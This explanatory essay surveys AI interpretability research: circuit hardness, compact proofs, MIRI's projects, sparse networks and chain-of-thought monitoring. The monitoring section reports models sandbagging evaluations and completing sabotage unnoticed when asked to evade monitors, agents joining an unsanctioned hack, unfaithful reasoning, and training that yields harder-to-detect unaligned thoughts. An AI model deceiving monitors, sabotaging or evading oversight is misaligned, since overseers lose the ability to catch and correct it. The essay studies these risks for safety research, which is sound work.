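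The hardness results all concern the worst case. The usual way to prove one is to take a problem already known to be hard and build a network whose weights encode it, so that finding the circuit would solve the problem. Gradient descent is not known to produce such weights. The satisfiability problem, which asks whether any assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true, is an encouraging precedent. It is also NP-complete, yet since about 2000 engineers have routinely used programs that solve it to check computer chip designs. Adolfi and colleagues note that one can translate the single-input circuit problem into satisfiability and try the same programs on it.

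They accept that training could in principle produce easy networks, but say the evidence so far suggests that it doesn't. Researchers have meanwhile kept working on methods that don't guarantee the best answer. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes one whose computation grows roughly with the square of the number of components it examines. Unless P = NP, a method this fast must miss the smallest circuit in some networks, but those may be networks that nobody would ever train. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) works on a smaller scale and gives provable guarantees for circuits in vision models.

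### One network with several correct explanations

A circuit still needs an interpretation, and there may be more than one. The first section described the nine-parameter network as counting the inputs that are 1 and subtracting 2 if both are. The network can also be described as computing whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then subtracting the second answer from the first. This description fits the four original inputs because A − B is 1 exactly when at least one input is 1, and the output A − 2B equals (A − B) − B.

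Experiments on the network's insides cannot show which of these descriptions is right. If a researcher overwrites A with its value from a different input and leaves B alone, the output is exactly what the counting description predicts. If the researcher instead overwrites the combination A − B, again leaving B alone, the output is exactly what the other description predicts. Exhaustive searches of small networks trained on logical functions have found the same ambiguity on a larger scale. Several circuits could reproduce one behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and different algorithms could pass the causal tests perfectly.

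Two descriptions of a network that make the same predictions for every input and every intervention will also predict the same dangerous behavior, so an engineer could safely use either. The results are a bigger problem for anyone who expects the weights to contain one true statement of the network's aims. A thermostat can be correctly described as trying to keep a room at 20 degrees or as a metal strip that bends and opens a switch, and only the first description mentions an aim.

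### Proofs that a small model works

Understanding how a network works can make a proof about it much shorter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 very small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average, and the researchers worked out how. Each model had a single attention head, which gave about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, and then copied what it attended to. In the sequence 39, 39, 40, 39, the 40 gets about 3.4 parts of the attention and the three 39s get 3 parts together, which is just enough for the model to output 40.

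There are about 16.8 million possible sequences, and running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy in about 2^47 arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues used the model's structure to shorten the proof. They showed that if a model is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related sequences with four. That proof took about 2^25 operations, some four million times fewer, and guaranteed an accuracy of 95%. Even shorter proofs relied more on the explanation of how the model works. They replaced parts of the model with simplified versions and assumed the worst about whatever was left over. These took about 2^21 operations, but the best of them guaranteed only 70% accuracy, and some guaranteed almost nothing.

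| Proof | Operations (approx.) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Use the model's structure | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Best of the shorter proofs | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Worst of the shorter proofs | 2^21 | 0.0003% |

The guarantees weakened for the same reason that the interval method gave −2 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. Each simplification leaves a small error. When nobody knows how the errors combine, a proof must assume the worst case, and in one case this made the bound on the total error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short, humanly understandable reason why such errors stay small. If they are right, a network could work reliably even though no compact proof of its reliability exists. This conjecture supports the idea that some networks are unreadable in principle more strongly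 than anything else discussed here.

People had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how one could generate them automatically from a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with a single list of features. The proof tracks the difference between the real activations and the crosscoder's version of them, layer by layer:

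error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + (new error in this layer)

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and every layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound after ten layers is already above 10. With current crosscoders, the method gives a useful bound for some single layers but none for a complete model, even though the main experiments used a model with just 33 million parameters that writes children's stories.

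Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether the features researchers read belong to the model at all. A sparse autoencoder is a stand-in for part of the model, and it may match that part on ordinary text but not on unusual text. In their example, swapping synonyms into a sentence about culturing a pathogen changed the active features to ones about workplace culture. For a given sentence, they formed a continuous set of activations that covers many such rewordings, then computed a guaranteed limit on how far the stand-in could differ from the real layer anywhere in that set.

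Ladner and Althoff obtained such limits for every layer of GPT-2, a model from 2019. In the later layers the limits were too large for the features to be very useful. Deliberate attacks also found growing errors there, so the proof method was not the only cause. Retraining the stand-in for one layer with verification in mind cut its limit by about 90%. Even so, of the 20 most active features on a sentence, there were only two or three that they could prove would survive rewording. Some of this instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its prediction of the next word for 21% of one-word substitutions. Ladner and Althoff cannot yet join the layers into a proof about the whole model, and they point out that a perfectly accurate stand-in might still have no feature for something dangerous.

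### Turning a network into a program

Tegmark and Omohundro recommend using a neural network to discover an algorithm and then discarding the network, rather than proving things about the network itself. They agree with Yudkowsky that the insides of language models look "far too messy" for easy verification. But they think neural networks are special because of how well they learn, and that once the learning is over, ordinary code could do the same job just as efficiently. An AI would extract the algorithm from the trained network and write it as a program with a proof attached, and people would then run that program.

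In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated this for small recurrent networks, which process a list one item at a time and carry forward a set of numbers called the hidden state. Their system looks for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly, then simplifies its weights without changing its behaviour, as with the rescaling in the first section. Next it looks for patterns in the hidden states. In a network trained to add binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters, matching the four possible combinations of two bits. One bit was the current digit of the answer and the other was the digit to carry. The system then searched for the simplest formulas linking inputs, bits and outputs, and wrote them in Python.

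The system produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write programs from examples, solved 30, and it failed 13 of the tasks that the system solved. The system's programs came from the networks, so this is direct evidence that people can sometimes turn inscrutable weights into readable code. But the tasks were ones like adding or comparing short lists of whole numbers, and Michaud and colleagues had left out any that the networks could not learn perfectly. Parts of the method also scale badly. To decide which cluster stands for which string of bits, the system tries every possible assignment, and there are 24 for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

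*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) applies this approach to attention in language models, which is far from producing a program that could replace a whole model. There may be no short program that could do so if much of what a language model has learned is a huge number of facts and exceptions. A billion lines of correct Python would be easier to check automatically than a matrix, but not obviously easier to understand.

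Omohundro's forecast about theorem provers has come true. AI now proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, and Ladner and Althoff used it to translate their own proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This removes much of the difficulty of finding proofs, and even a proof from an untrustworthy AI can be relied on once a trustworthy checker has accepted it. But someone still has to specify what should be proved. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep writing the specifications, with help from AI, and suggest starting with clear cases such as a computer that nobody can access without valid credentials. They put off the question of how to specify "don't drive humanity extinct", so Yudkowsky's question about what the theorem would be is as pressing as it was in 2021.

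### What "in principle" can mean

The claim that networks are unreadable in principle is false as a matter of logic for any precisely stated property of a fixed network with limited inputs, because a long enough computation would settle whether the property holds. A more interesting claim is that no feasible computation could settle it. The complexity results support this claim only for networks built to be difficult to analyze. The proofs about small transformers are counterexamples, but only for networks built to be simple. Nobody has shown which kind of network a large language model resembles.

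Aims pose the additional problem that nobody has a precise statement to test. One could define a network's aim by what its outputs would bring about in a wide range of situations, but that definition needs a model of the world as well as the network. One could also define it as an internal representation of a goal that drives the network's choices, but whether a network has such a representation might depend on which explanation of its weights is used. No precise definition exists yet, but that is a poor reason to think none ever will.

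The strongest claim, that no method could recover what a network is aiming at, also rules out methods other than proof. People often establish what someone is aiming at without a formal proof, as courts do when they convict on evidence of intent. Gross and colleagues themselves suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with arguments about what typically happens. Tegmark and Omohundro object that a hostile system could manufacture evidence, which is a good reason to be suspicious of such arguments when the stakes are high. Yudkowsky made a weaker claim in his exchange with Omohundro. He wrote that theorems of the kind Omohundro wanted would be "very hard" to prove, and that nobody should dismiss the gap "even if it's a solvable problem".

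## Attempts to build AI that is readable from the start

Anyone who rejects deep learning because nobody can read the networks needs a way to build more readable AI. MIRI tried to invent one that would replace gradient descent. Other projects, including a later one at MIRI, kept the networks and tried either to make them produce readable reasoning or to train them with far fewer connections.

### A replacement for gradient descent

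In 2018 MIRI announced that it was looking for new foundations for optimisation, "designed for transparency and alignability from the get-go". Optimisation here means searching for something that scores well, as gradient descent searches for weights. MIRI wanted a procedure as broadly applicable as gradient descent, but with much better prospects for alignment. It expected an AGI built on principles like those of existing systems to be too opaque to align, even if researchers made those systems far more robust.

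The announcement gave few technical details. The ideas came from Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Fallenstein had begun a forerunner of the work about three years earlier. The staff wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language based on mathematical functions, and often thought about it in terms of type theory, the formal study of what kind of data each part of a program may accept and return. They wanted to find parts of cognition that could be "very transparent as cognition". They did not want to return to the hand-coded logic of early AI or rule out processes that, like those in a neural network, work below the level of words and symbols.

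MIRI judged its results mainly by whether they made its researchers less confused about ideas such as "optimisation". It was not trying to match machine learning on computational efficiency, speed of development or ease of use, and it wrote that its algorithms would not be distinguishing cat pictures from other pictures soon. It kept the technical work private by default, so outsiders had no system to test or theory to criticise.

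By late 2019 MIRI was reporting steady progress but disappointing concrete results. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was flawed. They gave up partly because the work was going too slowly for how soon he thought AGI might arrive. Some staff left MIRI, some moved to other projects and some stayed to try to rescue the research. Many of them, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory.

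A critic later argued online that MIRI had bet against deep learning and lost. A commenter, writing as "we", replied that MIRI had expected its search for alternatives to fail but thought the possible benefit justified a long shot. The commenter added that the bet that mattered was that deep networks would be too opaque to align, and that MIRI had not lost it. The commenter gave this account of the odds after the search had failed, and the 2018 announcement was more hopeful. It called it "very possible" that MIRI would clear up enough confusion in time, and said that none of the staff expected the research to die soon. The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, because "very possible" doesn't have to mean likely.

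The failure is weak evidence for the view, held by some critics of MIRI, that no readable alternative exists, because only a small institute worked on the problem, for about three years, and Soares could not say what had gone wrong. It is better evidence that nobody will find an alternative quickly, which matters to anyone who thinks that people will not learn to read networks in time.

### Paying authors to write down their thoughts

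In November 2021, MIRI started the Visible Thoughts Project, a less ambitious effort that still relied on deep learning (MIRI, 2021). It set out to test the hypothesis that language models would be easier to understand if developers trained them to produce visible thoughts on the way to an answer. MIRI chose interactive fiction for the test because language models were already good at writing English and an author can explain why a story should go a certain way.

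In MIRI's sample story, the player arrives at a magical academy and hears a shout. Before continuing, the author notes that the shout comes from Morven, a student who has just found a zombie, and that the player's roommate recognises the voice but doesn't know about the zombie. The roommate then says he hopes Morven isn't about to set the academy on fire. Someone who had read the notes could have predicted this line.

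MIRI planned to train a model both to predict the next thought from the story so far and to predict the next piece of story from the story so far and a thought. The thoughts were supposed to help produce the story rather than justify it afterwards, and MIRI proposed to check this by changing a thought and seeing whether the story changed to match.

A story of 1,000 steps would run to about 300,000 words, most of them thoughts, and take a skilled author about two months. MIRI guessed that it needed about 100 such stories, or 20 years of writing. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten and $1 million for a batch of 100. Soares wrote that he had little hope for alignment plans that relied on human-readable thoughts, but that he and Yudkowsky wanted evidence about how far modern AI could work through such thoughts. He added that the project did not constrain how the network arrived at its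 thoughts internally, and so was less ambitious than Olah's work on circuits.

MIRI closed the project in May 2024. Its *May 2024 newsletter* (2024) explains that the project had neither produced the dataset nor found someone who could build an organisation to make one, and that the field had moved on. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that in mid-2023 the company saw the first results that made it confident it could scale up models that form their own chains of thought (written reasoning before the answer). OpenAI trains such models with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, so nobody has to write 30 million words of thoughts for them to imitate. Developers wanted chains of thought because they make models more capable, a side effect that Soares had thought plausible.

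### Words as a trace of thought

About six months after MIRI announced Visible Thoughts, Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect little from such methods. He wrote in item 32 of his 2022 list, which MIRI now hosts, that "Words only trace our real thoughts." A chess player who writes "this knight looks badly placed" records a conclusion but not the brain processes that led to it. Text written by people contains many such conclusions and very little of the processes behind them. Yudkowsky inferred that it is hard, and probably impossible, to train a powerful system purely on imitating human words, unless the system becomes powerful enough to contain an intelligence that works out what the humans were thinking. In that case, the words would no longer show how the system thinks.

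Item 32 is about imitation, and reasoning models also learn from rewards, so their success does not refute it. But its premise that words only partly reveal thought also applies to these models, whose chains of thought may be only a trace of what the network computes.

The trace should be informative because, when a problem is too long for one step of computation, some of the work has to pass through the text. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only so much in a single step. To solve a harder problem, it writes down an intermediate result and takes that text back in as input.

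The text can still mislead a reader, and Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways this happens:

- The model has already settled on an answer, and the reasoning is a justification made up afterwards. Researchers look for this by adding a hint that changes the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint.
- The model needs the extra computation that comes with writing more text, but the words do not describe that computation. Researchers alter or remove steps and see whether performance drops as it should.
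- The exact choice or order of words carries information that a reader can't see. Researchers reword the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning, and a drop in performance suggests that the wording mattered.

No single test detects all three. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's tests consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in the company's more powerful models. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, a 2026 paper, finds that large models follow their written steps more than small ones do. But a model that follows its written steps can still do important work that it never writes down.

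For safety, it may matter more whether someone reading the text can catch bad behaviour than whether the text describes the computation accurately. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied three open-weight reasoning models and found that the two do not always go together. When the models reasoned about security flaws, their activations contained relevant information that influenced the output, yet a monitor that had the correct answer did no better than always guessing the most common label. In another experiment, the prompt contained a hint attributed to an authority. A monitor could tell when the model had changed its answer, but seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

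Even an imperfect trace can be useful. In 2026 OpenAI's agents took part in an unsanctioned hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. Such a monitor comes close to answering the question in item 25, whether the system was planning to kill us, without anyone having to interpret the model's matrices. Item 32 may therefore underrate how much words reveal, even if it is right that they leave things out.

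### Whether developers are keeping the reasoning readable

In 2026, the three leading American developers all reported that at least some of their models had become harder to monitor. The clearest case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

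Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI asked for the evasion. Overall, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol did. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and inferred that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But Astra can do far more than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, so this limit is less reassuring for Astra than it would be for them.

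One possible reason is a change of architecture. News reports in September said that Astra uses "recurrent depth", meaning it passes activations through the same layers several times before producing any text. A model that ran a block of 20 layers five times would do 100 layers' worth of computation before writing a word, and nobody could read the intermediate results as text. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the reports. Hashim quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, as saying that, if the reports were true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki responded that OpenAI was committed to keeping chains of thought interpretable. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that he had also co-written a 2025 paper that asked developers to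 disclose changes like this one.

OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor but released it anyway. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that concern for reputation may not be enough to keep reasoning readable. Anthropic reported slightly more control over the chain of thought in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in an earlier Mythos model. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, but still found its reasoning legible and saw no spontaneous attempts to obscure it. Some reasoning has also begun to drift away from ordinary English. When OpenAI published the reasoning of agents involved in one incident, it printed plain-language interpretations beside the original text.

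Developers could make matters worse by punishing bad thoughts. Yudkowsky warns in item 27 of his list that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces aligned thoughts and partly unaligned ones that are harder to detect. Davies and Bearman have the same concern about training that penalises particular content in a chain of thought. The other pressures would remain even if developers avoided this mistake. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a November 2026 report by Pachocki and fourteen colleagues, found that models get better at reasoning without written steps when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some changes of architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. The report concludes that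 models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

Reasoning models are the closest thing to a success for the Visible Thoughts project, but they were readable because of a limit on how much a network could do in one step. Developers have a commercial reason to remove that limit.

### Networks with most of their connections removed

A readable chain of thought leaves the matrices as inscrutable as before. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI changed the matrices instead. An ordinary neuron connects to thousands of others, which makes it easy for the network to spread one concept over many neurons and give each neuron several meanings. Gao and colleagues trained networks in which nearly every weight is zero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

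They did this by adding a step to normal training. After each update, the procedure keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. It begins with all the weights and gradually keeps fewer. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The procedure also limits activations, so that about one in four is nonzero at the points where this limit applies.

The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text, and searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do each one. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

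The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full, with 12 nodes (neurons and other single channels) and nine connections. One neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find where the quotation began and copies the value of the second, which gives the type of mark needed to close it.

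Understanding another circuit let the researchers predict a mistake. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. It picks the number by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the model writes two closing brackets if the average is above 0.15. Two opening brackets among ten fragments of text average 0.2, and one averages 0.1, so the model gets both cases right. But if the nested list grows to 40 fragments, the average falls to 0.05 and the model writes one bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues found that long lists did cause this error, both in this model and in ordinary networks of similar ability.

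The researchers picked tasks that looked simple, but examining each of the three circuits by hand still took about a day of a researcher's time. The six channels in the bracket circuit had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubted that anyone could have traced the circuit without already knowing the task. They also warned that freezing the other parts at their averages is an imperfect test of whether the full network uses a circuit.

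The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues think that such models are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of ordinary ones, and that nobody will be able to build a readable frontier model this way. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3 has. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) lists the same two obstacles.

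Gao and colleagues hope that sparse models can still help people understand ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and sent the change across a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. They suggest building a sparse model in this way for a narrow but important subject, such as deception. This would take fewer resources than explaining everything a frontier model does.

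### What later sparse networks added

In an ordinary network, a single weight rarely means anything by itself. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whether this is still true when most of the weights are zero. They set one of the remaining weights to zero and recorded where the network's predictions changed. A language model then proposed short rules for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". To test a rule, they switched the weight back on only where the rule applied. A rule counted as good if this restored most of the lost accuracy and switching the weight on everywhere else instead restored little. The rule also had to work on new text and apply to no more than half of it.

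| Network | Nonzero weights with a reliable short rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of Python code | 15% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model of the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small general language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training therefore makes individual weights much easier to explain, but most of the remaining weights in both sparse models still failed the test. A rule for when a weight matters also falls short of explaining what the weight does.

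In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the activations rather than the weights. Their network has five layers and writes children's stories. Each layer contains a block of 8,192 neurons, of which only the eight most active can pass on a signal at any moment. They measured readability by having a language model describe what activates a neuron, then use the description to guess which new passages would activate it. The guesses were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary network that predicted the stories equally well and 50% for chance.

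When the network completes "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat", 11 neurons are enough to reproduce 95% of the probability it gives that word. One of them represents hunger, and setting it to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and words such as "spin" more likely.

The cost was much lower than for sparse weights. Across 35 networks, Korznikov and colleagues fitted the formula

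prediction error ≈ 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M measures the width of the block and K is the number of neurons that may be active. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the error by about 3%, and making the block about 2.3 times wider brings it back down. The comparison with a network that had no limit at all was less favourable, since the ordinary network with the same error had only an eighth as many neurons in each block. Nobody knows whether the formula holds for large models. The attention heads also had no such limit.

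### A light push or a strong one

In an online discussion of the weight-sparse models, one participant argued that this whole approach faces a dilemma. On this view, deep learning works because training can organise knowledge in whatever way lowers the error, and nothing guarantees that the result will be easy for a person to understand. If developers push only lightly for readability, the network stays almost as messy as before, but if they push hard, they restrict the flexibility in training that made it capable.

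In 2022 Elhage and other researchers made a small change to a model's design, replacing the usual function inside each neuron with one that favours fewer active neurons. More neurons then seemed to respond to a single concept, and performance did not suffer, but the researchers noted that the change might hide a neuron's other meanings rather than remove them. A tool called Tracr takes a more extreme approach, converting a program written by a person into the weights of a transformer. People can read the result because they wrote the program, so Tracr cannot produce anything its users don't already know how to program.

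Results with sparse networks make the dilemma less absolute. Gao and colleagues found that removing more weights from a model of fixed size made it more readable but less capable, as the objection predicts. When they made the model larger but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, both readability and capability improved. Korznikov and colleagues also achieved a large gain in readability with moderate drawbacks. These results show a workable compromise for small models, but no one has shown that it extends to models capable enough to be dangerous.

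One of the developers of the weight-sparse method replied that the figure of 100 to 1,000 was pessimistic, because the team had focused on getting the method to work at all rather than on making it efficient. The developer still doubted it would ever be as efficient as ordinary training, but thought a readable model 100 times behind the frontier would be extremely valuable for working out a theory of intelligence. Gao and colleagues want to build a series of such models up to the level of GPT-3.

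One way to escape the dilemma, according to the participant who posed it, was to discover the structure that training was approximating and build it into the network. The network might then become both more readable and more capable, and companies would adopt the design without persuasion. The work would be dangerous halfway through, when researchers knew enough to make AI more powerful but not enough to make it safe. The developer thought such a gain in capability unlikely, since even a complete understanding of a GPT model would probably improve efficiency less than the same effort spent on ordinary capabilities research.

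## The objection that any capable learning system would be hard to read

The case against deep learning assumes that some other kind of AI would be easier to read. MIRI's search for one failed, and the most readable networks that researchers have trained so far are small. Several critics think this was to be expected, because a capable AI has to represent a complicated world and so would be hard to read whatever method produced it.

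### A causal diagram without its labels

People who want a readable alternative often point to causal diagrams of the kind the computer scientist Judea Pearl popularized. One example has five nodes. The season affects whether a sprinkler runs and whether it rains, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. If each node is either on or off, the model needs only 11 probabilities. Four of them give the chance of a wet pavement for each combination of sprinkler and rain.

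John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) that the diagram looks readable mainly because of its labels. A program that uses it makes no use of what "sprinkler" means. The same program could model something else entirely, and Wentworth gives an example:

| Node | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
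| 1 | Season | Season |
| 2 | Sprinkler | Room temperature |
| 3 | Rain | Exercise |
| 4 | Wet pavement | Sleep quality |
| 5 | Slipperiness | Productivity the next day |

If someone replaces the labels with random strings, the program works as before, but a reader has to find out what each node stands for. Wentworth thinks connecting the parts of a model to things in the world is exactly what interpretability is about, and that the problem is the same for a node as for a neuron. A label doesn't solve it, because someone still has to check that a learned model's "tree" node reliably tracks trees. Wentworth suggests people may be lucky that deep learning is ahead, because nobody looks at its unlabelled numbers and imagines they understand them.

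But some of the diagram is readable without labels. Node 1 affects node 5 only through node 4, so if someone forces node 4 on, the first three nodes stop making any difference to node 5. Researchers studying a neural network that had learned the same facts would have to discover this by experiment. A commenter on Wentworth's post made the more general point that finding out a network was reasoning on a big causal diagram would be great progress, even if researchers couldn't name the nodes, and that anyone who builds the diagram directly already has this knowledge.

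This advantage shrinks as nodes have more causes. A node with two causes needs four probabilities, but a node with 30 needs about a billion. Designers can avoid listing them all by giving each cause a weight, adding up the weights of the active causes and passing the total through a fixed function. A node that works this way is very similar to a unit in a neural network.

Byrnes agreed with Wentworth's main point but thought the title of *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* was too strong, because one method may need far fewer unlabelled numbers than another. If a causal model can do a job with five numbers and a neural network needs 5,000, the network is harder to read. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is readable in practice, since looking through even a trillion numbers at one per second would take about 32,000 years. Byrnes expects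 any AGI to be more like the second case. Nobody has built a causal model with the abilities of a large language model, so the real ratio is unknown.

A researcher in probabilistic programming, which expresses models as programs that handle uncertainty, was more hopeful. He pointed to software that learns handwritten characters as short programs, which people can read because the designers chose the building blocks. He also said that a game engine, Pixar's rendering software and an epidemic simulator are models of the world that are far more readable than trained networks, although each may be too complex for any one person to understand. Byrnes answered that a model of everything from tire colours to etiquette and mathematical intuition might be a billion times more complicated than the handwriting software, and he did not see how anyone would label its parts. The game engine shows that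 a very large model can be readable, but people wrote it, and the dispute is about whether a machine could learn a model like that.

### Brains, chips and matrices

In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, 1a3orn argues that general intelligence probably has to be connectionist, meaning built from a massive number of simple, uniform, connected units. Animals became smarter by growing more neurons, even when larger heads made childbirth dangerous. Flying animals had to stay light, so their neurons became smaller and more densely packed. Engineers spent decades writing specialised programs to recognise images, transcribe speech and translate text, and trained networks overtook those programs within a few years. 1a3orn does not call this evidence proof, but asks anyone who disagrees for a theory that makes predictions.

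The engineering record is better evidence than the biology. Octopuses, birds and humans became intelligent separately, but their common ancestor probably already had neurons, so all three evolved intelligence from the same basic component. Engineers have tried other designs. Cyc, a project that began in 1984, tried to write down common sense as logical rules, and it never came close to general intelligence. Its failure is strong evidence against writing an intelligence by hand, but weaker evidence against a machine that learns and stores what it learns in a format people understand.

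1a3orn next claims that matrices in a digital computer are the easiest to understand of the connectionist systems known to be possible. Neurons in a brain fire at irregular times, and the exact timing affects how their connections change, so cause and effect are hard to trace. In an analogue chip, the weights would be physical properties of the components, and measuring even one might take a lot of work. A digital network computes in a fixed order, and anyone with the file can copy it and run it again. 1a3orn allows that people may find ways to make matrices more readable, as work on sparse networks has since done, but the claim covers only the very few designs already known to work.

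### The complexity of everything people have written

The main premise of *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* is that a model's complexity comes from what it learns about. 1a3orn asks readers to imagine a different kind of model that learned from all human text and reached the same perplexity as GPT-4. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, and a perplexity of 8 means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. 1a3orn predicts with high confidence that this model would also be very hard to interpret at first. A text model has much more to represent than an image model, which builds up from lines and curves to eyes and faces, because people write about all kinds of real and imaginary things.

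*Why Not Sparse Hierarchical Graph Learning* (2025) explains why a small, readable core would not capture enough of this. A few components account for much of the structure in the data, but the rest is a long tail of finer detail, which is also why models keep improving smoothly as they grow. Suppose there are a million patterns, and the second most common turns up half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The first 1,000 patterns then account for 52% of all occurrences, but covering 90% takes about 237,000.

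1a3orn goes further and writes that the apparent inscrutability of these models has "little-to-nothing to do with deep learning". Experiments with sparse networks count against this. The neurons in Korznikov and colleagues' sparse network were much easier to describe than those in an ordinary network that predicted children's stories equally well. Both had learned about the same stories, so the difference must come from how the researchers built and trained them. But both networks consisted of matrices, so the result is a better argument for changing deep learning than for abandoning it.

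Finally, 1a3orn compares a trained network with Tycho Brahe's tables, which looked hopeless to interpret until Kepler found his laws in them. Kepler succeeded because planetary motion has a short description, and a trained network may not have one. In a later discussion, one writer argued that a network can be inherently confusing, since there may be no way to state its organising principle in fewer than 500 million parameters.

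1a3orn is optimistic because researchers have already explained or controlled parts of networks. They have found neurons for Pokémon and for Catholicism. They also mostly removed a maze-navigating network's tendency to seek cheese, using the first simple method they tried on the first network they looked at. They speculated that something equally simple might remove deception from a more sophisticated model. These successes show that some parts of a network have short descriptions, but researchers tend to find those parts first, so the rest may be harder to describe.

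### Writing facts in or learning them

In a comment on *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Byrnes presented the objection as a dilemma. He was puzzled by Yudkowsky's 2022 tweet about GPT-3 and asked whether the source code of a more readable AI would contain facts such as "tires are usually black".

If the code stated that tires are black, the programmers would also have to write in the exceptions, since some tires are other colours and black ones don't look black when they are muddy. Code that covered the whole world like this would be too long and complicated for anyone to understand. If the code did not contain such facts, it would have to define a learning algorithm that worked them out. That algorithm might be simple and clear, but GPT-3 is hard to understand even though the algorithm that trained it was simple and clear too.

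The second half of the dilemma can be escaped, because people can know every line of a learning algorithm without knowing what it will learn. For example, the two nine-parameter networks in the first section agree on all their training examples but not on every other input. With a good enough theory of gradient descent, developers could predict which of the two training would produce, and so how it would behave on those other inputs, without reading its weights. Statisticians have such a theory for fitting a straight line to data by least squares, where a formula gives the one best line.

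Byrnes accepts that learning could become more legible in this sense, and notes that it is unclear why neural networks generalise so well to examples they were not trained on. He sees this as a question about the theory of learning rather than about how a network represents its knowledge. The distinction is fair, but a theory of learning might do more for alignment than an understanding of those representations, because developers could use it to reject a training method before it produced anything dangerous. No theory yet comes close to doing this for a large language model.

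### Legg's theorem about simple predictors

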